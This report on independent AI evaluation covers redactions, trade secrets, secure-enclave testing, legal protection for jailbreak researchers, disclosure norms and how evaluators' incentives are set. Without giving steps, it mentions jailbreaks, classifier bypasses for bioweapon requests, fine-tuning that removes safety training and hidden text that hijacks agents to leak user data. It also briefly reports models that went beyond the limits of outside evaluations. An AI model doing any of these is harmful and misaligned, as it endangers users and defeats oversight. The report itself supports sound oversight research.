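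But the argument is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A competitor could copy a method, but would learn much less from a growth rate, or from a statement that computing power was unlikely to become a bottleneck. Anthropic did let METR publish some results of this kind. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other redactions protected methods and how many protected numbers useful only to investors or rivals. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and it had commercial as well as safety reasons for secrecy. A company in that position can sincerely believe it is redacting for safety and still redact too much.

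McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis could fill some gaps if it included figures Anthropic had removed from METR's report, but it would be less useful if it only gave the company's interpretation of evidence that remained secret. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but considered them acceptable in exchange for the investigation, and suggested that the US Congress ask to see the full report.

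### Publication clauses in drug trials

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, and some have measured it. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their products, and their contracts with the doctors who run the trials often include conditions on publication.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson, Johansen and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, read the protocols (the plans researchers submit before a trial begins) for 44 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols (91%) constrained the researchers' right to publish. In 22 trials (50%), the company owned the data, had to approve the article, or both. None of the articles from these trials mentioned the constraints.

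In a larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm, You and colleagues collected 647 protocols for randomised trials with industry involvement, approved by six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 (70%) mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company could reject the article or at least review it beforehand, while only 39 agreements (9%) imposed no constraint. Researchers eventually published 268 of the trials whose agreements the team could read, and 197 of the articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 cases the authors' statements suggested they had been free to publish, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained restrictions.

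These studies counted clauses, not cases in which a company used one to suppress a result. The 86% figure also combines a right to reject an article with a much weaker right to read it first. The two studies do show that restrictions were common and that readers usually didn't know about them.

That is the closest parallel with AI evaluation. The sponsor of a trial and the developer of a model both want a good result, and both control something the researchers need. The medical evidence suggests that if evaluators had to rely on developers' goodwill to mention restrictions, many reports would leave them out. METR addresses this problem by stating its terms at the top of a report and saying whether redactions affected its findings.

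Full publication could do more harm in AI than in medicine, which weakens the comparison. Results about a drug's side effects rarely help anyone hurt patients, so there is little reason to hide them except to protect the company's profits. But a detailed account of how Anthropic accelerates its research might make the world more dangerous. Medicine's argument for disclosing restrictions on publication therefore applies to AI evaluators better than its argument for publishing all the data.

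In other ways, AI evaluators are worse off. Drug companies have to show trial results to a regulator before they can sell a new drug, so the regulator sees evidence that never appears in a journal. Other researchers can also run new trials of a drug once it is on sale. By contrast, nobody can repeat METR's measurement without Anthropic's internal data, and nobody outside the two organisations was guaranteed to read METR's 100-page report.

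Both studies looked at trials that ethics committees approved before 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance as a condition of publication. Registration lets outsiders notice when a trial has started but its results never appear. AI evaluators have no equivalent, and in METR's four-company pilot a developer could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. A public register listing the evaluator, question and start date of each assessment would reveal very little of use to competitors and make it much harder to hide that a report was completely suppressed.

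## How can trade secrets be protected without hiding the findings?

Developers who cut passages from a report usually say that publishing them would reveal trade secrets or make the world less safe. Under US and EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it requires no registration, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. A model's weights, a method of filtering training data and a list of failed experiments can all qualify.

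The owner of a trade secret can take legal action against people who steal it or break a promise to keep it, but not against a competitor who discovers the same method independently. A developer can normally show a secret to an evaluator without losing protection, as long as the evaluator has agreed to confidentiality and the developer controls who sees the material. Companies share secrets with suppliers on the same basis. Publication ends the protection for whatever it reveals. The developer could claim damages from an evaluator who broke the agreement, but that would not make the information secret again.

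An evaluator can often publish a conclusion without revealing the secret behind it. In the four-company pilot, for example, METR reported a limit on the models' hidden reasoning but kept the details of their architecture private. But confidentiality agreements can cover much more than trade secret law does. An evaluator could breach one by publishing an embarrassing test result, even if the result would be useless to a competitor.

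The EU's trade secrets directive protects people who reveal a secret in the public interest to expose misconduct or illegal activity, and US law protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to officials or a lawyer. Neither clearly protects an evaluator who wants to publish evidence of a danger that is legal.

### Four reasons for withholding

People often use "sensitive" or "confidential" for information that developers withhold for different reasons. For example, in an account of its own security, METR (2026) puts model architectures, release dates and internal incidents in the same top category. A competitor could profit from the architecture, but an internal incident may be of more interest to the public than to a competitor.

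| Reason | Example | Who could judge the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | A method that makes training cheaper | A technical expert who knows what competitors already know but works for none of them |
| Danger if misused | A prompt that gets instructions for a weapon out of a model | A government or independent specialist in that weapon |
| Security of the company's systems | The kinds of behaviour that the monitoring software misses | A security engineer who can inspect the software |
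| Personal or legally privileged data | An employee's answers in an interview, or a lawyer's advice about an incident | A data protection authority for personal data, a court for legal privilege |

The reasons for withholding information also stop applying at different times. A training method loses its commercial value once competitors have it, and a gap in monitoring is no longer dangerous to reveal once the company has closed it, but instructions for a weapon can stay dangerous for decades. Removing names may be enough to protect an employee.

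A developer can have more than one reason to withhold the same information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that developers guard model weights because training costs tens of millions of dollars, and that governments and companies increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. When both kinds of reason apply, the developer should give both, because if it mentions only safety, readers can't tell whether it would have withheld the information for profit anyway.

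### When the secret is the evidence

Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes its models improve twice as fast. An evaluator needs to understand the method to judge whether the acceleration will continue. A one-off trick will soon stop helping, but a method that lets each model train a better successor might keep helping. However, the method may also be the most valuable thing the company owns, and publishing it could speed up competitors. Anthropic gave these two reasons for its redactions in METR's assessment.

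The evaluator could still publish the size of the effect, whether the cause is likely to persist, and what evidence would change its conclusion. A government could learn much of what it needs to know from a statement like "We expect this method to keep working for at least two more generations of models," which doesn't explain the method. Competitors would also learn that such a method exists, which might be enough to make them look for it.

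Readers still could not check the evaluator's judgement. A second evaluator who independently reviewed the same evidence would help, but each additional person who sees the evidence could leak the trade secrets.

### Can evaluators keep secrets?

Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks from giving evaluators access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They report that developers restrict access because of such concerns, which leaves evaluators without information they need.

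METR is an example of a careful evaluator. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six confidentiality levels and gave each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation could see its outputs. New employees practised answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warned staff not to bet on prediction markets about subjects they might have inside knowledge of. It also told them not to confirm that METR *lacked* access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it did have access to.

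These precautions did not prevent two security incidents that year. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had built the application with AI-generated code, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login. An attacker asked an agent for the key, got it, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free. METR's experiments are so large that it did not recognise the extra use as theft.

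In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their login details. METR had received a tip that the attackers might want access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching one of its databases, with a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished evaluation results. The database should have held no sensitive material, but METR had included some by mistake. METR took the tool offline during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher then found and reported.

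METR says that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It bases this on its own investigation and the work of its security consultant, Calif, which checked the March findings. The May incident is more worrying for developers, even though the thieves in March took something, because the March key opened only public models. In May, METR's protection of secret material failed because someone had put the material in the wrong place. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

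Outside evaluators can also lose control of the models they test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI (2026) describe incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of an outside evaluation.

Developers also worry that evaluators will reveal their secrets to competitors. Someone who has seen how Anthropic trains its models might assess OpenAI next, or take a job there. Even without copying any files, they could save a competitor months by telling it which approach works. A confidentiality agreement forbids this, but a breach is hard to prove, and the law generally lets people use their ordinary skills and experience in a new job. Cooling-off periods reduce the risk, but the longer they are, the fewer experts will agree to become evaluators. Developers already face the same problem with their own engineers, who also change jobs and know far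 more of the company's secrets.

### Company devices and supervised rooms

A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping its documents on its own premises. Gomez and colleagues list "clean rooms" as one way to manage auditors' access, along with tiers of access and limits on its duration and speed. In a clean room, the auditor reads sensitive files on the developer's machines and takes away only what the developer allows.

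Developers have already tried less strict versions of this. METR's embedded team uses Anthropic's hardware, and METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site at OpenAI. METR was not paid for that investigation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators published detailed findings about how the agents had coordinated, so working on company premises doesn't have to prevent a useful report.

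If evaluators can examine confidential material only on the developer's premises, their report is harder to check. Once they leave, they may be unable to return to the evidence when someone questions their conclusions. The developer may also see which files they open and guess what they will criticise. A contract could require the developer to keep an unaltered copy of everything the evaluators used, so that a second evaluator or a court could examine it later.

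### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Some tests require neither side to show its secrets to the other. The evaluator's secrets are its test questions, which may leak into a model's training even by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. They propose running the test inside a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt its memory so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. The procedure is roughly as follows:

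1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. Both sides check that this matches software they trust.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted. Either side may hide parts of its code from the other if those parts can use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
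4. The code runs only after both sides have approved it.
5. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute tried an early version with OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software. They used GPT-2, an old, publicly available model, and five rows of a dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret. As far as Trask and colleagues know, the 2026 pilot was the first to protect both a company's proprietary model and an outsider's private test. Brundage's organisation AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind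 could not see the prompts or the answers.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it below 7% for a small model and close to zero for a larger one. Trust is a harder problem, because the protection fails if the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider work together against a user, or if the secret keys inside the chip leak. Chip designers have also accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed, so users have to trust whoever houses the machine.

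In the pilot, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud where it was tested, so its weights were safer than the evaluators' prompts. Testing on another company's cloud would give evaluators more assurance but put Google's weights at greater risk.

An overall score also doesn't show readers what the model wrote, and an evaluator who receives only scores can't follow up on a strange answer. Readers also need to know that the developer tested the same model it sells. *Attestable Audits* (2025) partly solves this by having the enclave publish a digital fingerprint that links the result to a particular model. But that method tests a smaller, compressed version of the model, so readers have to assume that the full version would behave similarly.

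Enclaves are most useful for running a fixed set of private questions on a secret model. They wouldn't have helped METR find the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey, and they can't show why a company's research is speeding up. Evaluators need documents and interviews for that, and someone still has to decide how much of that material the public may read.

### Regulators, labels, expiry dates and referees

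An evaluator could give its full report to a regulator and a summary to the public. The regulator could then demand more evidence or act on the findings, even those too dangerous to publish. Readers would have to trust the regulator to understand the report and to object if the summary was misleading. Confidentiality duties, such as those in the EU, may also prevent officials from telling the public what they know. This arrangement has been little tried in AI. Neither METR's reviews for Anthropic nor the four-company pilot relied on a regulator reading the full text.

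Labels are much easier to introduce. The developer marks each cut, gives one of the four reasons and briefly describes what is missing. METR could dispute one of Anthropic's labels in the Opus 4.6 report only because Anthropic had written something more specific than "confidential". California already requires some developers to explain their redactions. Labels have no downside for readers, but an unchecked label is only the developer's claim. A statement from the evaluator, such as the "redaction summary statement" that opens METR's four-company report, is more useful.

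If a redaction had an expiry date, the developer would have to publish the missing passage after, say, a year or justify the redaction again. This would suit security flaws and training methods better than weapons information. No developer seems to have tried it on a risk report. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so commercial secrets may lose their value quickly. But the findings become outdated just as quickly, so a passage published a year late would mainly help historians and anyone checking whether the developer had been honest.

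A neutral referee could read each disputed passage and decide whether the developer may remove it. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with evaluators so far, the developer has the final say. Brundage and colleagues propose a mediator for disputes over access, who could also handle disputes over redactions. A referee would add some delay and be one more person who could leak, and readers would have to trust the referee's competence. This remedy has been tested much more thoroughly in medicine than in AI.

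### How the European Medicines Agency decides

Companies that want to sell a new medicine across the EU must send their clinical trial reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Since 2016, EMA has published many of these reports under Policy 0070. Drug companies feared that competitors would copy the reports to get their own products approved in other countries, according to *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*. EMA lets the companies submitting reports remove commercially confidential information, which it defines as non-public information whose release may harm the company's legitimate economic interests.

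A company first sends EMA the reports with its proposed redactions marked but still readable. For each report, it fills in a table that quotes the exact text it wants to redact and explains how publication would hurt its business. EMA rejects a proposed redaction if the information is already public, contains nothing innovative or should be published in the public interest, or if the company's justification is insufficient or irrelevant. The company then submits a final version with a visible label over each redaction that EMA accepted.

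A company that disagrees can go to the EU's General Court. If it asks the court to block publication in the meantime, EMA publishes a version that keeps the disputed passages hidden until the court rules on that request. This delay is reasonable because EMA couldn't take back a secret once competitors had read it.

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives the results of the first year:

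| | Total published | With redactions the company proposed | With redactions EMA accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Pages | 1,308,244 | not reported | 134 |

The 145 documents contained 454 claims. EMA accepted 24% of them and rejected the rest, sometimes for more than one reason. The most common reason was insufficient justification, which it gave 216 times. It also found that the information was already public in 172 cases. The accepted claims covered details of laboratory methods, manufacturing processes and future development plans, among other things.

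Drug companies evidently ask EMA for much more secrecy than they can justify, at least when they are new to the procedure. Their requests seem to have succeeded less often since then. Certara, which sells services to drug companies, reports that EMA accepted commercial redactions in only 3 of 46 later applications related to COVID-19. AI developers may also ask for more secrecy than they can justify, but nobody has tested their claims in this way.

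In reply to Prescrire, a critic that called for an official audit, EMA has said that only about one page in 10,000 was redacted. That figure doesn't show whether the missing passages were important. Evidence from before the policy is mixed on how much is hidden by secrecy in medicine. *Lack of proportionality* cites some reviews in which unpublished trials added little to what doctors already knew, and others in which they showed that a drug was harmful or didn't work.

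The procedure also takes a lot of work. In the first year, EMA could not meet its target of publishing within 60 days of a drug's approval, and 35% of the final packages had errors that made them unsuitable for publication. EMA suspended the programme in December 2018, when it had to leave London because of Brexit. According to *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024), the programme resumed in 2020 for COVID-19 medicines, and a wider relaunch began in September 2023. The drug industry association EFPIA suggested that EMA check redactions only when someone requests the document. That would save work, but many unjustified redactions would probably remain.

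EMA does not publish its decisions on individual confidentiality claims, so outsiders can't easily check whether it accepts too many. Companies can also avoid the procedure by leaving secrets out of the report. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that a senior Janssen official recommended this as the safest way to protect them. AI developers could do this more easily, because they have more freedom over what goes into a risk report than drug companies have over a trial report.

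A referee for AI audits would probably accept more secrecy claims than EMA does. Patents often protect a new drug, so its maker can publish trial results without giving competitors the right to copy it. AI developers rely more on secrecy, and a risk report may describe the methods they want to protect. EMA judges only commercial claims, so an AI referee would need other experts to assess claims about weapons or security. Drug companies also cooperate because they need EMA's approval to sell their products, and a referee appointed by agreement wouldn't have that power.

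A developer could still try the procedure voluntarily. A referee could probably have ruled on the five redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report within a few days. Reviewing METR's 100-page assessment of Anthropic's research would take much longer, and the referee would need to understand AI research nearly as well as METR does.

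## What can researchers test and publish without the developer's permission?

A researcher who has no agreement with a developer can buy an ordinary account, test the product and publish the results without showing anyone a draft. But they see only what any customer sees, and they lack the permission that invited evaluators have. Proving that a safeguard fails requires getting past it, which usually breaks the developer's terms.

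*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists problems that outsiders found in released models. Some attacks worked because the researchers wrote in less widely used languages, and others removed a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Yet companies have reduced special access for researchers, started charging for it or ended it, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026).

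### The legal risks

Customers accept a developer's terms of service when they open an account. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid users to extract output automatically or bypass safety measures. On a literal reading, a script that sends ChatGPT 300 prompts breaks the first rule, and a successful jailbreak breaks the second. The company can then close the account and could, in principle, sue.

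Longpre and colleagues know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it harder. A researcher who loses an account may also have to abandon other projects that depend on it.

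US computer misuse law adds a second risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. A developer could argue that jailbreaking does this, although Longpre and colleagues say the legal analysis is complicated. Many violations of the act are also crimes. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a model's racist answers are a flaw, but not obviously a security flaw. The department's policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

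A third law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers asked for an exemption because the law hindered their work, and by 2024 someone had filed a similar request for research into bias in AI systems.

Some tests are illegal even with the developer's permission. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* reports that users of xAI's chatbot Grok made at least 20,000 images of a kind the European Commission had declared illegal. A researcher measuring how easily Grok produced such images would have risked breaking the law too.

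The account suspensions are better documented than the legal threat. Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI developer suing a safety researcher. Their closest example is OpenAI's attempt to have a New York Times lawsuit dismissed, in which it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. But a researcher without a lawyer may not want to depend on that. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder tests, such as ones that produce text instead of disturbing images. These discussions included only people who had chosen to do the research, so they could not show how many others had given up altogether.

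### Two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises, which they call safe harbours. In the legal one, the developer agrees not to sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith. The developer also treats their work as authorised under computer misuse law, makes no claim under copyright law, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the research. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the proposal, the developer must not be the only judge of good faith.

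A promise not to sue doesn't stop a developer from closing a researcher's account halfway through a study. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer therefore makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an appeal and restores any account it suspended by mistake. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse, or independent reviewers could examine suspensions afterwards.

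If researchers are protected from lawsuits and account suspensions, attackers may pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, so an attacker who never reported the flaw would get none. This works for lawsuits, because a court can review the evidence afterwards. It works less well for account suspensions, because a developer that sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon has to decide immediately whether to stop them. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but it would exclude people who have no university or non-profit to vouch for them.

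*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard reporting form, so that developers can reproduce problems and decide which to fix first. It also proposes disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws and legally protect researchers, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. Software security has had much of this for years, including CVE numbers, which are public identifiers that let everyone refer to the same flaw. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour from its policy on CVE numbers, so the existing system would need changes to catalogue them.

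### What developers have promised

In 2024, none of the seven leading developers that Longpre and colleagues examined gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. OpenAI offered partial protection, having extended its safe harbour to academic safety research after reading a draft of their paper. The HackerOne entry in the table is a standard promise, published in January 2026, that any HackerOne customer can adopt.

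| Policy | Does it protect jailbreak research? | When may the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 proposal | Yes | After an agreed period, usually 90 days |
| OpenAI's bug bounty rules | Yes, as "model issues research" | When OpenAI authorises it, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* | No | When Anthropic gives written notice, with no time limit |
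| HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* | Yes, if the developer adopts it | Not covered |

A company may protect research without paying for it. OpenAI's original bug bounty programme rewards people for reporting flaws but not for jailbreaks, even though the rules protect jailbreak research. OpenAI (2026) added a bounty in March 2026 for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. That makes reports easier to check, but a hijack that works one time in ten could still harm many people if an attacker tried it on thousands of users. The new programme also excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns for which researchers must apply.

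Anthropic encourages people to report jailbreaks by email, but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the policy in which it promises not to sue. It also keeps the sole right to decide who acted in good faith, the condition Longpre and colleagues most wanted to remove. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants can earn up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak that reveals harmful biological information. The reward is generous, but the program doesn't help researchers who want to study a different danger or whom Anthropic didn't accept.

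The HackerOne statement comes closest to the legal safe harbour. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from its terms and promises not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. The protection covers only that company's own systems and may not apply to people who demand payment for their findings or copy a model to build a competing product. It doesn't include a way to appeal an account suspension. Neither HackerOne's announcement (2026) nor CyberScoop named a frontier developer that had adopted the statement. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but as of May 2026 its bounty page there did not list the protection.

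Companies can also change these policies whenever they like. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour, which would protect researchers even from developers whose own policies offer no protection.

### Publishing on a deadline

Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the vendor privately, wait for a set period and then publish, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The researchers need no contract to publish, because they found the flaw themselves and never promised to keep it secret. The delay gives the vendor time to protect its customers but doesn't let it keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

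OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers less than this. Both want researchers to wait for permission before publishing, and OpenAI's 90 days is only a target. A researcher who publishes without permission may lose whatever protection the policy offers. OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* reserves the right to publish if, for example, the vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action.

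A fixed deadline works well for ordinary software because a programmer can usually find the faulty code, correct it and send out an update. Model behaviour is harder to fix. Suppose a university researcher discovers the trick from the earlier example, which got 30 of 200 requests for help with biological weapons past a developer's classifiers. The developer could block that exact wording in a day, but attackers would rephrase it. Removing the underlying weakness might require a new classifier or more training, and even that might not work. OpenAI gives a similar reason for excluding model safety problems from its original bug bounty, saying they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

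After 90 days, the classifiers might be almost as weak as before. Publishing the trick would help attackers, but staying silent would leave the public trusting a safeguard that doesn't work and give the developer less reason to fix it. The researcher could instead publish the 15% failure rate at the deadline and hold back the trick. Readers would have to trust that figure until another expert repeated the test.

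A trick that works on one company's model may also work on others. If the researcher warns only one developer before publishing, the others get no time to prepare, so a shared reporting system would be useful. Researchers can publish many flaws without delay. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or favours one political party, publishing the evidence helps its users and is of almost no use to attackers.

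### The DeWitt clause

Software vendors were trying to control test results long before AI developers were. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill of the University of Wisconsin compared the speed of several database products and published the results. Oracle's product did badly. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept him, but vendors began adding terms, now known as DeWitt clauses, that barred customers from publishing test results.

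A right to comment would let vendors point out testing mistakes, while a veto also lets them block accurate results they dislike. Database vendors had reason to worry about mistakes, since a database can run slowly because the tester set it up badly. One vendor in ITPro Today's *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* defended the clause as a way to check the setup before publication. AI evaluations can go wrong in much the same way, since a tester who gives a model poor tools will underestimate what it can do.

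DeWitt clauses lasted for decades. In *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), Databricks announced that it was dropping its own and urged competitors to do the same. Its rival Snowflake made a similar change, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*. Amazon's terms, quoted in Small Datum (2020), let it test the products of companies that tested its own and publish the results, regardless of those companies' own terms. Databricks and Amazon had large teams that could run and respond to such tests, but a university researcher has no product to offer in exchange.

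In *Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt credits the study's influence to its use of product names. Vendors responded with better numbers in each new release, and he thinks they would have dismissed an anonymous comparison as an academic curiosity. Independent AI researchers can also make comparisons that name products. METR, which depended on the companies' cooperation in its four-company pilot, tried not to invite comparisons between them.

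At least one AI developer has used a restriction similar to a DeWitt clause. In customer terms that were online in January 2026, xAI barred the use of tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. Read literally, this is broader than a DeWitt clause because it forbids the testing itself, not just publishing the results.

### Models that anyone can download

Researchers can avoid many of these restrictions by studying open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 2 was an early favourite because researchers could attack it on their own computers without risking an account ban. Researchers also get white-box access without asking, and can keep an unchanged copy of the model so that others can repeat the experiment.

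Access to a model's weights makes test results easier to interpret. When a closed product refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. A researcher who has the weights can test the model alone.

Researchers can also publish more freely, though the developer's licence still applies. Llama 2's licence ends a user's right to the model if they use its outputs in intellectual property litigation, but Meta cannot delete the user's copy or change the results.

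Disclosure deadlines are less useful for open-weight models, because a developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the old one. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so publishing another jailbreak adds little danger. It is more important to find out what the model can do without its refusals, ideally before release.

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't give a researcher the training data, the developer's test results or the records of what its staff knew. A researcher may find that the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but cannot tell from the weights whether the developer missed this or knew and released the model anyway. Researchers can also learn little from one company's model weights about how another company monitors the agents it uses internally. To get this information, they need the developer's cooperation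 or a law that compels it.

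## Who chooses and pays the evaluator, and does that change the findings?

Researchers who test public products don't need anyone's approval, but they see only what customers see. Evaluators who want to see more usually need an invitation from the developer, and they have a reason to be lenient because the developer can invite someone else next time.

An evaluation can be lenient even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose five evaluators differ in how much evidence they demand before they call a model safe. If the developer knows their records and picks the least demanding one, the public gets a lenient verdict that the evaluator believes. The other four will notice who got the work, and any of them that needs work may start giving developers the benefit of the doubt.

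Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs models to test and documents to read, or it will have little to publish and little to show its donors. The AI governance non-profit Fathom points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the amount of access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. METR, which doesn't charge for its assessments, has admitted that some of its choices in the four-company pilot were affected by the need for good relations with the companies.

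### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives change findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the regulator a yearly audit from an auditor they choose and pay. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

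Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and, for a randomly selected half, made four changes over two years:

- **Assignment:** the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to accept.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
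- **Re-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

The researchers also re-checked some plants that had stayed on the old system. Auditors there had reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 56%. At plants on the new system, auditors reported about 67% and the re-checks found about 62%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

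The new system did not eliminate inaccurate readings. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old system reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, while re-checks found 19% in that range. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% in that range, while re-checks found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, which shows that the new system did more than attract honest auditors.

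About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants on the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants on the old system account for some of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. These plants probably cleaned up because an accurate audit was likely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

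Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that the bonus and the re-checks may each have had an effect. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants on the old system after a re-check of one of their clients there. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

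### Which parts could AI copy?

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy, because someone only has to collect the money and pay it out. But in Gujarat the pool's money was raised for the study, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether companies would keep paying into a pool that funded unwelcome reports about them.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and they specialise, so SecureBio could not take over METR's work on automated research. An outside body might have only two or three suitable candidates. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in such cases. That would save effort, but it would also give the evaluator and the developer more time to become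 friendly.

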